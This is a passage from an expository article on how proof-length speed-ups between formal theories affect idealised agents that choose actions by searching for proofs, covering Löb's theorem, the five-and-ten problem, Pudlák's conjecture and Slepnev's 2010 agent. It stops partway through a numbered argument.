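# How proof-length speed-ups distort the choices of agents that decide by searching for proofs

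## Formal proofs, self-reference and agents that decide by proof

A proof-searching agent is a computer program that chooses between actions by looking for formal proofs about their results. For each available action, the program tries to derive a statement of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u" from a fixed set of axioms, and it acts on the statements it derives. Researchers in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, developed such agents between 2010 and 2015 as idealised models, far too slow for practical use. The models were appealing because the agent, its surroundings and its reasoning are all mathematical objects, so researchers could prove theorems about what the agent would do, including the mistakes it would make.

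To ensure that the search ends, the agent usually examines only proofs up to a certain length. Since Kurt Gödel announced a first result in 1936, logicians have shown that extra axioms can enormously shorten the proofs of some statements that were already provable without them. An agent with more axioms may therefore find a proof that an agent with the same limit but fewer axioms misses, and the two may act differently on the same facts.

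### Theories and the length of their proofs

A theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal theory as one for which a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A program can then check any finished proof. Finding proofs is harder. A program can reach every proof that exists by generating every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one, but if a sentence has no proof, the search for one runs forever unless the programmer has set a limit.

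The main example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms give the rules for "the next number", addition and multiplication, and they include a principle of induction, which states that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property that a formula of PA can express, but it is routine to check whether a given formula is one of them. PA is much weaker than the set theory in which mathematicians ordinarily work, but it is strong enough to prove facts about computer programs. Whenever a program without inputs halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does.

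A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal theory containing enough arithmetic proves every truth about the natural numbers. Provability is relative to a theory, since a sentence that one theory cannot prove may be an axiom of another.

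In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) measures proof length in characters rather than lines, because a "three-line" proof might have a first line too long for any physical computer to store. The number of characters also depends on notation. Traditional PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, with one S for each step up from zero, so a million takes a million and one symbols, compared with twenty in binary. Critch's proof system uses binary numerals and also permits abbreviations, as practical proof software does. A limit of ten thousand symbols is therefore well defined only once the axioms, the rules and the way of writing numbers are fixed.

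### How arithmetic expresses facts about proofs

PA is a theory of numbers, but the agents need to reason about programs that search for proofs. Gödel devised a code that represents formulas as numbers. In the worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 5, so the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as the exponents of the first three primes gives the formula's code, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factorises into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from its code. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a code too.

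Checking a proof now amounts to a calculation with numbers. There is a formula of arithmetic that is true of numbers x and y exactly when x codes a proof, in a given theory T, of the sentence coded by y. Prefixing this formula with "there is a number x such that" gives the provability predicate of T. Logicians write □φ for the sentence obtained by applying this predicate to the code of a sentence φ.

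Four statements that sound alike in English need to be distinguished. "T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, is a claim made from outside T that a proof of φ in T exists. "T proves φ within k symbols", written T ⊢ₖ φ, is also a claim from outside T, and a finite check settles it. By contrast, □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that T itself may prove, refute or leave undecided. So is its bounded counterpart □ₖφ, which expresses that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), whose results come with machine-checked proofs, uses a formula for □ₖφ that ranges only over codes below a bound computed from k. There are finitely many such codes, so the search needed to evaluate □ₖφ always ends, while the search for □φ may not.

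Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows how far the outside and inside statements can differ. Let ⊥ be a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, and let Con(T) be the sentence "not □⊥", which expresses that T proves no contradiction. If T is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, then Con(T) is true, but T does not prove it. The theorem also implies that PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but not sound. The added axiom is false, but if it led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA), which the theorem rules out.

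### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a theory T proves sentences that are provably equivalent to their own provability in T. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result. If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" (in symbols, □φ → φ), then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □φ → φ seems to express only modest trust in T, namely that φ is true if T proves it. Every sentence of this form is true if T is sound, but the theorem shows that T can prove one only when it also proves φ.

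The short proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* relies on the diagonal lemma, which says that for any property a formula can express, there is a sentence B such that T proves "B if and only if the code of B has that property". The other steps are routine manipulations of □. The proof starts by assuming that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B for which T proves that B is equivalent to □B → φ.
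2. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable; and T proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. Applied to B → (□B → φ), this gives □B → (□□B → □φ).
3. T also proves that anything provable is provably provable, so it proves □B → □□B. With step 2 this gives □B → □φ.
4. The supposition was that T proves □φ → φ. Chaining the two implications gives □B → φ.
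5. But □B → φ is equivalent to B, so T proves B, and hence it also proves □B.
6. From □B and □B → φ, T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T), so a theory T that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

The six steps do not take proof length into account. *Math for AI safety* (2026) poses as an open problem how much longer the shortest proof of φ can be than a given proof of □φ → φ. An agent with a limit on proof length needs the answer if it is to rely on the theorem. A limit also changes what a theory can prove about itself. For any particular φ and k, T proves □ₖφ → φ. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, T proves φ, and the implication follows. If φ has no such proof, T can prove "not □ₖφ" by ruling out each of the finitely many candidates, and the implication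 again follows. In the second case, however, the proof may be vastly longer than k, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with k, so an agent that stops at k symbols may not find it.

### A world that contains its agent

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, proposed the setting that later work adopted, which consists of two programs. The agent, A(), returns an action. The world, U(), calls A() and returns a number, the payoff. Both programs are deterministic and take no input, and the agent has access to the source code of both. A() can refer to its own code without circularity through quining, a standard programming technique that lets a program contain a description of itself. The task is to write A() so that U() returns as high a number as possible, for many different worlds.

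In an ordinary control problem, the outcome depends on a variable that somebody can set. Nesov (2010) pointed out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that the agent here has to control programs without parameters, whose code already determines their outputs. It can do this only by reasoning about that code. "A() returns 10" states that a program halts with a certain value, so it is a sentence of arithmetic, and a theory such as PA can prove conditionals that contain it. Slepnev's agent searched for proofs up to a maximum length, where each proof established a conditional from an action to a payoff, and took the action with the highest payoff it had found.

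The standard test case is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the world in this way:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The right choice is 10, and simple reasoning leads to it. If A() = 10, the condition in the first line of U() holds, so U() returns 10. The same reasoning about the other line shows that if A() = 5, then U() = 5. These are intended proofs, meaning that they derive the payoff from how the world program uses the action, without analyzing the agent's code. Both are short, and an agent that finds only these proofs chooses 10.

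The problem comes from the meaning of "if" in a formal theory, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Every conditional with a false premise is therefore true, such as "if 7 is even, then 3 is greater than 100". Logicians call these conditionals vacuously true. Suppose the agent returns 5. Then "A() = 10" is false, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" is true, but so are the versions with a payoff of 0 or a million. All of these conditionals are also provable in principle. The agent is a program that halts, so PA proves "A() = 5", hence "not A() = 10", and hence every conditional that starts from "A() = 10". A proof that traces the agent's run is too long for the agent to find, because the run includes checking every candidate proof up to the limit, but there may be shorter proofs. The agent's choice therefore depends on which of these conditionals it proves before it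 stops.

A reader's comment under Slepnev's post makes the point without any proofs. Suppose action 1 pays 1000 and action 2 pays 5, and an agent relies on a module to predict what each action would bring. The module reports that action 1 would bring 1 and action 2 would bring 5, so the agent takes action 2 and receives 995 less than it could have. Read as conditionals of logic, both reports are true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1. Penalising the module for false statements, which the commenter had once thought might be enough, would not prevent this, because the advice caused the choice that made it true.

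Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent certain it will not take the ten assigns that action probability zero, so calculating the expected payoff given the action involves dividing zero by zero. Ideally, the agent would use a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if a mathematically settled fact, such as a program's output, were different. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) held in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that no satisfactory theory of such statements existed. Slepnev had hoped that proof search might make a separate theory unnecessary, at least for an agent's reasoning about its own actions.

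That hope had some basis, because an agent using a sound theory does receive the payoff it proved for the action it chose. The conditional it finally acts on is true, and so is the premise, since the agent takes the action. It can misjudge only the actions it rejected. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, accordingly traced the problem to comparing actions. On this account, an agent content with proving that its chosen action reaches some fixed goal never relies on a conditional with a false premise, but an agent that wants the best action, or merely one better than a fallback, has to.

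One question is when an agent that compares actions will misjudge one. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent does so if it finds a spurious proof early enough to act on it. A spurious proof is a valid proof of a statement such as "if A() = 10, then U() = 0", which is true only because the agent leaves the ten. Another question is how far the choices of two agents can differ if they share the same code, world and search limit but search different theories. The limit is also arbitrary, and it remains to be seen whether changing it changes the agent's preferences, for example whether an agent that takes the ten when it searches up to k symbols still takes it at 2k.

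## How much a stronger theory shortens proofs, 1936 to 2026

In 1936, Gödel announced a result on the lengths of proofs in a two-page note. It concerned a sequence of systems of arithmetic. The first has variables only for numbers, the second adds variables for sets of numbers, the third adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Logicians call it a speed-up when a sentence's shortest proof in one theory is much shorter than its shortest proof in another. Gödel claimed that no computable function bounds the speed-up from one system to the next. For some theorems with a proof of length n in the second system, the shortest proof in the first is longer than 2^n. For others it is longer than a tower of n twos, and the same holds for any other function of n that a program can calculate.

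Gödel measured a proof's length by its steps, not its symbols. Buss notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel never supplied a proof of his speed-up claim. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, proved the version that counts symbols. Rohit Parikh in 1973 and Jan Krajíček in 1989 proved the version that counts steps, but only for languages whose function symbols each take a single argument, which excludes + and ×. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for a language that includes them.

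The two measures give different results because a single step can contain a formula of any length, so infinitely many theorems can have proofs with a fixed number of steps, such as fifty. Buss found infinite lists of theorems that the stronger system proves within one fixed number of steps, while the number of steps they need in the weaker system grows without limit. This cannot happen when length is counted in symbols, because only finitely many strings have at most n symbols, and so only finitely many theorems have proofs that short. For those that the weaker system also proves, the shortest proofs in that system have a maximum length. This maximum is a function of n that bounds the speed-up, but no program can calculate it. From here on, length means the number of symbols unless another measure is named.

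### A sentence about the length of its own proofs

A provable sentence can have only very long proofs. For example, let N be a googolplex, 10 to the power 10^100. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G has no PA proof of fewer than N symbols".

Suppose PA had a proof of G with fewer than N symbols. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, so PA would also prove that G has a proof of fewer than N symbols, which amounts to the negation of G. PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and G is true. PA can still prove G by ruling out each of the finitely many possible proofs with fewer than N symbols. That proof is extremely long, and the argument above shows that every other PA proof of G also has at least N symbols.

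That argument assumed only one thing that PA cannot prove, which is that PA is consistent. The theory PA + Con(PA) has this assumption as an axiom, so the argument can be written there as a formal proof of G whose length does not depend on N.

The example needs a short name for N. A short formula of PA defines exponentiation, so a few symbols are enough to describe a googolplex. Written as a binary numeral, N would have more than 10^100 digits, and any proof of G in any theory would have to contain them. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (Rosko, 2026) notes that, in general, the gap is large compared with the length of the bound's description, but not compared with the bound itself.

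Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved a general version in Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Their theorem covers every theory T that contains IΣ₁ (a fragment of PA with induction only for properties of a simple form) and proves no false sentence of the type "this program halts". For any computable function f and any number e, they construct a sentence that T proves, but only by proofs whose Gödel number is at least f(e). In their coding, a proof of n characters has a Gödel number of roughly 2^n.

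One choice of f starts with e and replaces x by 2^x, e times. For e = 3, this gives 8, then 256, then 2^256, so the theorem guarantees a proof of only about 256 characters. For e = 4, it guarantees a proof of about 2^65536 characters, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The theorem concerns T alone and does not compare it with a stronger theory.

### The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's result compares proof lengths in a theory with and without a new axiom, and it applies to almost any new axiom. A theory is decidable if some program can determine, for every sentence, whether the theory proves it. ‖π‖_T is the length of the shortest proof of π in the theory T.

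**Theorem.** Let T be a theory and σ a sentence such that T + ¬σ is undecidable. Then for every computable function f, T proves some sentence π whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof of π in T + σ.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some computable f bounds the speed-up, so that every theorem π of T has a T-proof of length at most f(‖π‖ in T + σ). We may assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we can replace f(n) with the largest of f(0), ..., f(n), which is also computable.

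1. Take any sentence φ and let π be the sentence "σ or φ". T + not-σ proves φ exactly when T proves "if not σ, then φ", and this is logically equivalent to π. So T + not-σ proves φ exactly when T proves π.
2. T + σ always proves π, whatever φ is. The proof has three lines, which are the axiom σ, the logical truth "if σ, then σ or φ", and the conclusion "σ or φ". These lines contain σ four times, φ twice, and a fixed number of other symbols. Their total length, g(φ), is easy to calculate.
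3. If T proves π, the supposition gives a T-proof of length at most f(‖π‖ in T + σ). Since ‖π‖ in T + σ is at most g(φ), and f never decreases, that T-proof has length at most f(g(φ)).
4. This gives a program that decides T + not-σ. Given φ, it calculates f(g(φ)), generates every string up to that length, and checks whether any of them is a T-proof of "σ or φ". If it finds one, T + not-σ proves φ. If it finds none, step 3 shows that T does not prove π, so T + not-σ does not prove φ.
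5. But T + not-σ is undecidable, so no such f exists.

The program in step 4 may be too slow to use, but decidability requires only that its search ends. If f(n) were 2^n, and σ and φ had a hundred symbols each, the program would have to check strings of more than 2^600 symbols.

In the proof, the speed-up comes from sentences of the form "σ or φ", which are trivial to prove with σ as an axiom. Without σ, a proof in T has to derive φ from not-σ. Because T + not-σ is undecidable, no computable function of the length of φ bounds the length of the shortest such derivation.

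The condition on T + not-σ is easy to meet. If T contains IΣ₁ and does not prove σ, then T + not-σ is consistent. Alonzo Church proved that no consistent theory containing this much arithmetic is decidable. Saitou and Noguchi proved the speed-up theorem in Lean in this form. They needed a version of Church's theorem that assumes only consistency, because T + not-σ can be consistent and still prove falsehoods, as PA + not-Con(PA) does. They measured a proof by its Gödel number, and acknowledged that this measure of complexity is open to question. In one of their examples, f(x) = 2^(x+1), so adding σ reduces the smallest Gödel number of a proof to less than its logarithm. Since a proof of n characters has a Gödel number of about 2^n, the number of characters also shrinks to roughly its logarithm.

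The theorem does not require σ to be true. PA does not prove the false sentence not-Con(PA), so adding it as an axiom shortens the proofs of some theorems of PA by more than any computable factor, just as adding Con(PA) does. These theorems are true because PA proves them, even though their short proofs use a false axiom. An axiom's ability to give short proofs of true sentences is therefore no evidence that the axiom is true.

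For any f, infinitely many theorems of T exceed the bound. If only finitely many did, adding a large enough constant to f would give a bound that holds for every theorem of T, which the theorem rules out. A program can find an example by listing the theorems of T, computing the length of each one's shortest proof in both theories, and stopping at the first that exceeds the bound. But the theorem doesn't imply a speed-up for a sentence chosen for some other reason, such as "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", which may have equally short proofs in both theories.

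Speed-up concerns sentences that both T and T + σ prove. Adding σ usually also makes it possible to prove sentences that T does not prove, including σ itself, but this is due to the incompleteness of T. A search for proofs in T that stops at k symbols fails in the same way in both cases, but raising k eventually helps only if T proves the sentence.

### Finite consistency statements

The sentences "σ or φ" are artificial, and the proof by contradiction doesn't show what a hard one looks like. Finite consistency statements are more natural. For a theory T and a number m, Con_T(m) is the statement that no proof in T of length at most m ends in a contradiction, which makes it the bounded counterpart of Con(T). When m is written in binary, the length of Con_T(m) grows only as about log m.

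If T is consistent, every statement Con_T(m) is true, and even a weak theory can prove it by ruling out every candidate proof. There are at most about 2^m candidates (Joosten 2006, *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*). In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T itself has much shorter proofs of these statements, with length polynomial in m, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of m. Pudlák showed in 1986 that a large class of theories do. Friedman had already proved that the proofs must have length at least m^ε for some constant ε greater than 0. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2017) surveys both results.

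The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. Let δ be a sentence stating "δ has no T-proof of length at most n". By the reasoning used for the googolplex sentence, every T-proof of δ is longer than n. If δ did have a proof of length at most n, a further proof could verify this fact, and the two together would give a contradiction in T of length at most p(n), for some polynomial p. T can formalise this reasoning briefly, so T has a short proof of "if Con_T(p(n)), then δ". Con_T(p(n)) therefore cannot have a proof much shorter than n, since that would give a proof of δ of length at most n. If p(n) is n^c, setting m = n^c turns this bound into m^(1/c), which has the form m^ε. Shorter verifications give a smaller c and a stronger bound.

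For the upper bound, Pudlák used partial definitions of truth. A consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but T can define it for formulas of limited complexity, and a proof of at most m symbols contains only such formulas. T then proves that the axioms in such a proof are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so the proof cannot end in 0 = 1. The hard part is keeping the definitions and verifications short. The method works for finitely axiomatised theories that can code finite sequences, and also for PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose infinitely many axioms follow a few patterns. For the finitely axiomatised theories, given a rule for naming objects that the proof has shown to exist, the shortest proof that no proof of at most m symbols ends in 0 = 1 has a length between about m/(log m)² and a constant multiple of m.

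T + Con(T) has much shorter proofs of the same sentences. Its extra axiom is "for every x, Con_T(x)", and substituting the numeral for m gives Con_T(m). This proof consists of a fixed part and a few copies of the numeral, so its length grows like log m. Pudlák points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from this. If T proved Con(T), then T would have proofs of Con_T(m) of length about log m, which Friedman's lower bound rules out for large m.

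The table below uses m = 2^1000, which in binary is a 1 followed by a thousand zeros. The theorems do not specify ε or the exponent of the polynomial, so the table uses ε = 1/10 and an exponent of 2 for illustration only. It also ignores constant factors.

| Proof of Con_T(m) | Length in terms of m | Length for m = 2^1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every candidate | at least 2^m | at least 2^(2^1000) |
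| In T, upper bound | m^c | 2^2000, if c = 2 |
| In T, lower bound | m^ε | 2^100, or about 10^30, if ε = 1/10 |
| In T + Con(T) | log m | thousands of symbols |

Even with ε this small, no physical computer could examine every string up to the length of the shortest proof in T. It also could not examine every string of a few thousand symbols, so an exhaustive search would not find the proof in T + Con(T) either, although a person could write that proof in an afternoon.

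The speed-up here is roughly exponential, which is far less than the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem allows. Buss notes that finite consistency statements can also give the full speed-up for symbols, beyond every computable function, if m is described more briefly than by its binary digits, as with the googolplex. For example, m could be the value of a fast-growing computable function at 1000. If it is easy to verify that the description fits m, then T + Con(T) needs a proof about as long as the description, while T still needs about m^ε symbols.

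### Pudlák's conjecture

T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(m), the statement that no proof in T of length at most m reaches a contradiction. Pudlák asked in 1986 whether T also has polynomial-length proofs of such statements about a stronger theory. He conjectured that it does not when the stronger theory is T + Con(T). If T + Con(T) is consistent, T can prove each Con_{T+Con(T)}(m) by listing every candidate proof and checking that none reaches a contradiction, but it is not known whether T has proofs much shorter than that list.

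Pudlák sees this conjecture as the right finite version of Gödel's theorem. A proof in T that T is consistent would be worthless to anyone who doubted T. He thinks it matters more that, as a consequence of Gödel's theorem, no theory proves the consistency of every other consistent theory. The conjecture would extend this to proofs of limited length.

Two arguments support it. Joosten's is that if T is weaker than the theory under examination, it is hard to see how a proof in T could avoid listing all the candidates. The other uses Pudlák's lemma that if R has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. So if every theory T had short proofs of the finite consistency of T + Con(T), then every T would also have them for T + Con(T) plus the consistency of that theory, and so on for any fixed number of rounds. This makes such short proofs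 look less plausible but does not rule them out.

The conjecture implies that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. If T is inconsistent within m symbols, the proof of the contradiction is a certificate that can be checked in time polynomial in m. If NP and coNP were the same class, there would also be short certificates that no such proof exists. Pudlák shows how to turn these certificates into the axioms of a single theory S with polynomial-length proofs of all true finite consistency statements, including those for S + Con(S), which would contradict the conjecture.

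T can have short proofs of the finite consistency of a stronger theory. For T with finitely many axioms and the ability to code finite sequences, Pavel Hrubeš found a true sentence φ such that T does not prove φ but has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T + φ. He built φ by self-reference, so it remained possible that only contrived sentences behave this way.

Freund and Pakhomov (2017) gave a natural example in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. It uses a computable function F that grows so fast that PA cannot prove that F(x) has a value for every x, although it can prove this for each particular number. The slow consistency statement for PA is "for every x, if F(x) has a value, then the part of PA with induction for formulas of complexity up to x is consistent". PA does not prove this statement. The statement is still weaker than Con(PA), so adding it to PA is not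 enough to prove Con(PA).

Freund and Pakhomov showed that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA plus slow consistency. They first proved in IΣ₁ that if F(x) has a value, then PA plus slow consistency has no contradiction of length at most x. They then found PA proofs that F(m) has a value, with length polynomial in m. They also showed that the first step fails if ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency, so this method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture.

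The conjecture was still open in 2026. Rosko's October 2026 paper treats it as unproved and derives NP ≠ coNP from its case for finitely axiomatized theories. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, studies the broader problem of which true sentences φ make the finite consistency of T + φ hard to prove in T. Monroe shows that T has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T + φ if it has such proofs of its own finite consistency and a certain weak theory of arithmetic proves "if T is consistent, then T + φ is consistent". Monroe had earlier conjectured that a similar condition, with a somewhat stronger theory in place of the weak one, holds exactly when T has short proofs for T + φ. The 2026 version refutes that conjecture with Hrubeš's construction, in which the proofs are short but the condition fails.

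Even a much weaker claim than Pudlák's is unproved. The weaker claim is that for every theory S there is some consistent theory T whose finite consistency statements have no polynomial-length proofs in S. Joosten calls a counterexample S, if there is one, a fast consistency prover. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that one exists if and only if there is an optimal system for proving tautologies, which are propositional formulas that are true whatever the truth values of their variables. A system is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Monroe adds another equivalence using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting Turing machine with k states can run. There is no optimal system if and only if every sound theory of the relevant kind lacks polynomial-length finite consistency proofs for certain theories that have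 a true value of this function as an axiom, once k is large enough.

These results all assume that a program can recognise a theory's axioms in polynomial time. Joosten proves that no fast consistency prover exists if a program only needs to be able to list the axioms.

Neither the lower bound for Con_T(m) in T nor the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem depends on any of these conjectures. A proof of Pudlák's conjecture would also show that T + Con(T) has a more than polynomial speed-up over T for statements about the finite consistency of T + Con(T), at least where T + Con(T) has Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs of them.

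### Speed-up without new theorems

A stronger theory can also shorten proofs without proving any new sentences in the weaker theory's language. ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, proves exactly the same sentences about numbers alone as PA does. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, recall Pudlák's result that some of these sentences have far shorter proofs in ACA₀. The difference grows like a tower of exponentials, which begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536, 2^65536. The same holds for a version of set theory with classes compared with ordinary Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

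PA is undecidable, and the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski proof depends on undecidability, so a decidable theory might avoid the effect. The standard example is Presburger arithmetic, which describes the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication of two variables. It is also complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

Decidability rules out the most extreme speed-ups, those that no computable function bounds. Let T be a decidable theory and U any other theory in the same language. Given n, a program lists all sentences of at most n symbols. The list includes every sentence with a U-proof of at most n symbols, because a proof contains the sentence it proves. The program uses T's decision procedure to discard the sentences that T does not prove, then searches through all strings for the shortest T-proof of each remaining sentence. Each search ends because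 a proof exists. The length of the longest of these proofs is a computable function of n, and it bounds the speed-up of U over T.

The bound can still be very large. Daoud and Pakhomov compared two sets of axioms whose theorems are the true sentences of Presburger arithmetic. Both contain the same few basic axioms about addition. One set adds induction for every formula in the language. The other adds an axiom for each prime number p, which states that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, ..., or p − 1 when divided by p. The language has no short way to write multiplication by p, so the axiom spells out sums of p terms for each of the p possible remainders, which makes its length proportional to p².

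For each n, the test sentence states that division with remainder works for every divisor from 1 up to 2^(2^n). Defining multiplication by these numbers in stages keeps the sentence's length polynomial in n. The sentence also has a proof by induction whose length is polynomial in n. The proof shows that if x can be divided with remainder by y, then so can x + 1, since either the remainder grows by one, or it returns to zero and the quotient grows by one.

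Without induction, the proof has to use a very long axiom. To show this, Daoud and Pakhomov constructed, for each prime p, a number system that satisfies the basic axioms and the remainder axioms for all smaller primes, but in which division by p fails. It consists of the natural numbers and infinitely large elements of the form aX + b, where b is an integer and a is a positive fraction whose denominator has only prime factors smaller than p. X can be divided by every smaller prime, but not by p, because the quotient would contain X/p, which the system excludes. So the remainder axioms for primes below p cannot imply division by p. Any proof of the test sentence must use the axiom for some prime greater than 2^(2^n − 1), and is at least as long as that axiom. For n = 10, this means more than 2^1023 symbols, or about 9 × 10^307.

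The speed-up from induction is thus at least doubly exponential. It is at most triply exponential, because Daoud and Pakhomov showed that every true sentence of Presburger arithmetic has a proof of at most triply exponential length from the remainder axioms.

They found the same lower bound for real closed fields, the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which is also complete and decidable. One set of axioms states, for each odd degree separately, that every polynomial of that degree has a root. The other states that every non-empty set definable by a formula has a least upper bound if it has any upper bound. The test sentences assert that 2 has a y-th root for every whole number y from 2 up to 2^(2^n). These sentences have short proofs from the least-upper-bound axioms, but proofs from the polynomial axioms again require an axiom of doubly exponential length. Daoud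 and Pakhomov conjecture that a fixed number of exponentials also bounds the lengths of proofs from the polynomial axioms.

A sound theory that proves every true statement of the form "this program halts", for programs without inputs, cannot be decidable. PA, for example, proves this statement for every such program that halts and for no others, so a program that could decide which sentences PA proves would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Proof-searching agents therefore cannot avoid the larger speed-ups by adopting a decidable theory unless they give up some of these proofs.

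## The first agents with a limit on proof length, 2010 to 2011

In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent judges an action by what would follow logically if its program returned that action. Wei Dai, who first described the theory, left these inferences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", as Nesov recounts in *Controlling Constant Programs*. Slepnev's 2010 agent replaced the module with a search through formal proofs up to a fixed length.

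Slepnev had used such a limit slightly earlier, in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), for programs that read each other's source code and look for proofs about each other's output. The limit there was 3^^^^3, a number too large to write out even as a tower of exponents. Slepnev guessed that the programs would need a proof of length about 10,000, which meant trying about 2^10,000 candidates, far more than any computer could check. A commenter estimated that a home computer could check every proof up to length 50, a worldwide computing project up to 100, and a computer the size of the universe up to 500.

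### The agent in Newcomb's problem

The agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* searches a theory T for proofs of at most k symbols. It lists every sentence of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" that has such a proof, and takes the action with the largest u on the list.

Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes either only the second of two boxes (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). The first box always holds 1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts 1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

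```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    if A() = 2: box2 = 0
    else:       box2 = 1000000
    if A() = 2: return box1 + box2
    else:       return box2
```

The program calls A() twice, first as the prediction and then as the choice. If A() = 2, the second box is empty and U() returns 1,000. If A() = 1, U() returns 1,000,000. Both of these implications have short proofs that don't require examining the agent's code. An agent that finds the proofs takes one box and receives the million.

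The usual argument for taking both boxes holds the prediction fixed and varies only the choice, so the second action always brings 1,000 more. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, attribute this reasoning to causal decision theory, which changes the agent's physical action and leaves alone whatever the action does not cause. Slepnev's agent cannot reason this way because the prediction and the choice are both calls to the same program, A(), and assuming "A() = 2" fixes the output of both.

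One reader asked why the agent needed proofs, since it could replace A() in the world program with each action in turn, run the result and compare the payoffs. That would work for this version of Newcomb's problem, but it fails for a version in Nesov's post, where the predictor runs a program agent2() that always gives the same output as A() but is written quite differently. Replacing A() would then change the choice but not the prediction. A proof search can prove that the two programs agree and then derive the same two payoffs as before, if the longer proofs still fit within k.

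### Why a large enough limit protects the agent

Slepnev argued that a spurious proof, for example of "if A() = 1, then U() = 0", cannot mislead the agent. Suppose the agent proved both this sentence and the intended one, which gives a payoff of 1,000,000. The two payoffs contradict each other, so T would refute "A() = 1". T could then prove that action 1 brings any payoff whatever, such as a billion. The agent would find a billion at the top of its list and take action 1, which T has proved that it does not take. This cannot happen if T is sound, so the agent never finds the second payoff.

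This argument leaves out proof length. The agent will find the combined proof only if it fits within k. Nesov (2012) showed in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that if each of the two conflicting proofs has at most L symbols, the refutation that combines them is only slightly longer than 2L.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on the length of a spurious proof. Suppose the intended proof for some action has ℓ symbols, a proof of a different payoff for that action has n, and deriving a payoff of a billion from the two results takes c more. If n + ℓ + c were at most k, the agent's list would contain a payoff of a billion. Whichever action the agent then took, it would receive at least a billion by soundness, but payoffs in this world never exceed a million. So n must be greater than k − ℓ − c. If k is 1,000,000, and ℓ and c are 1,000 each, every spurious proof about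 that action has more than 998,000 symbols.

Spurious proofs just below the limit remain possible but do no harm. This follows from a simpler argument, not given in Slepnev's post, that relies only on the intended proof for the best action. Let u* be the best available payoff, and suppose that the intended proof for an action that yields u* has at most k symbols.

1. The agent finds this proof, so the largest payoff on its list, u, is at least u*.
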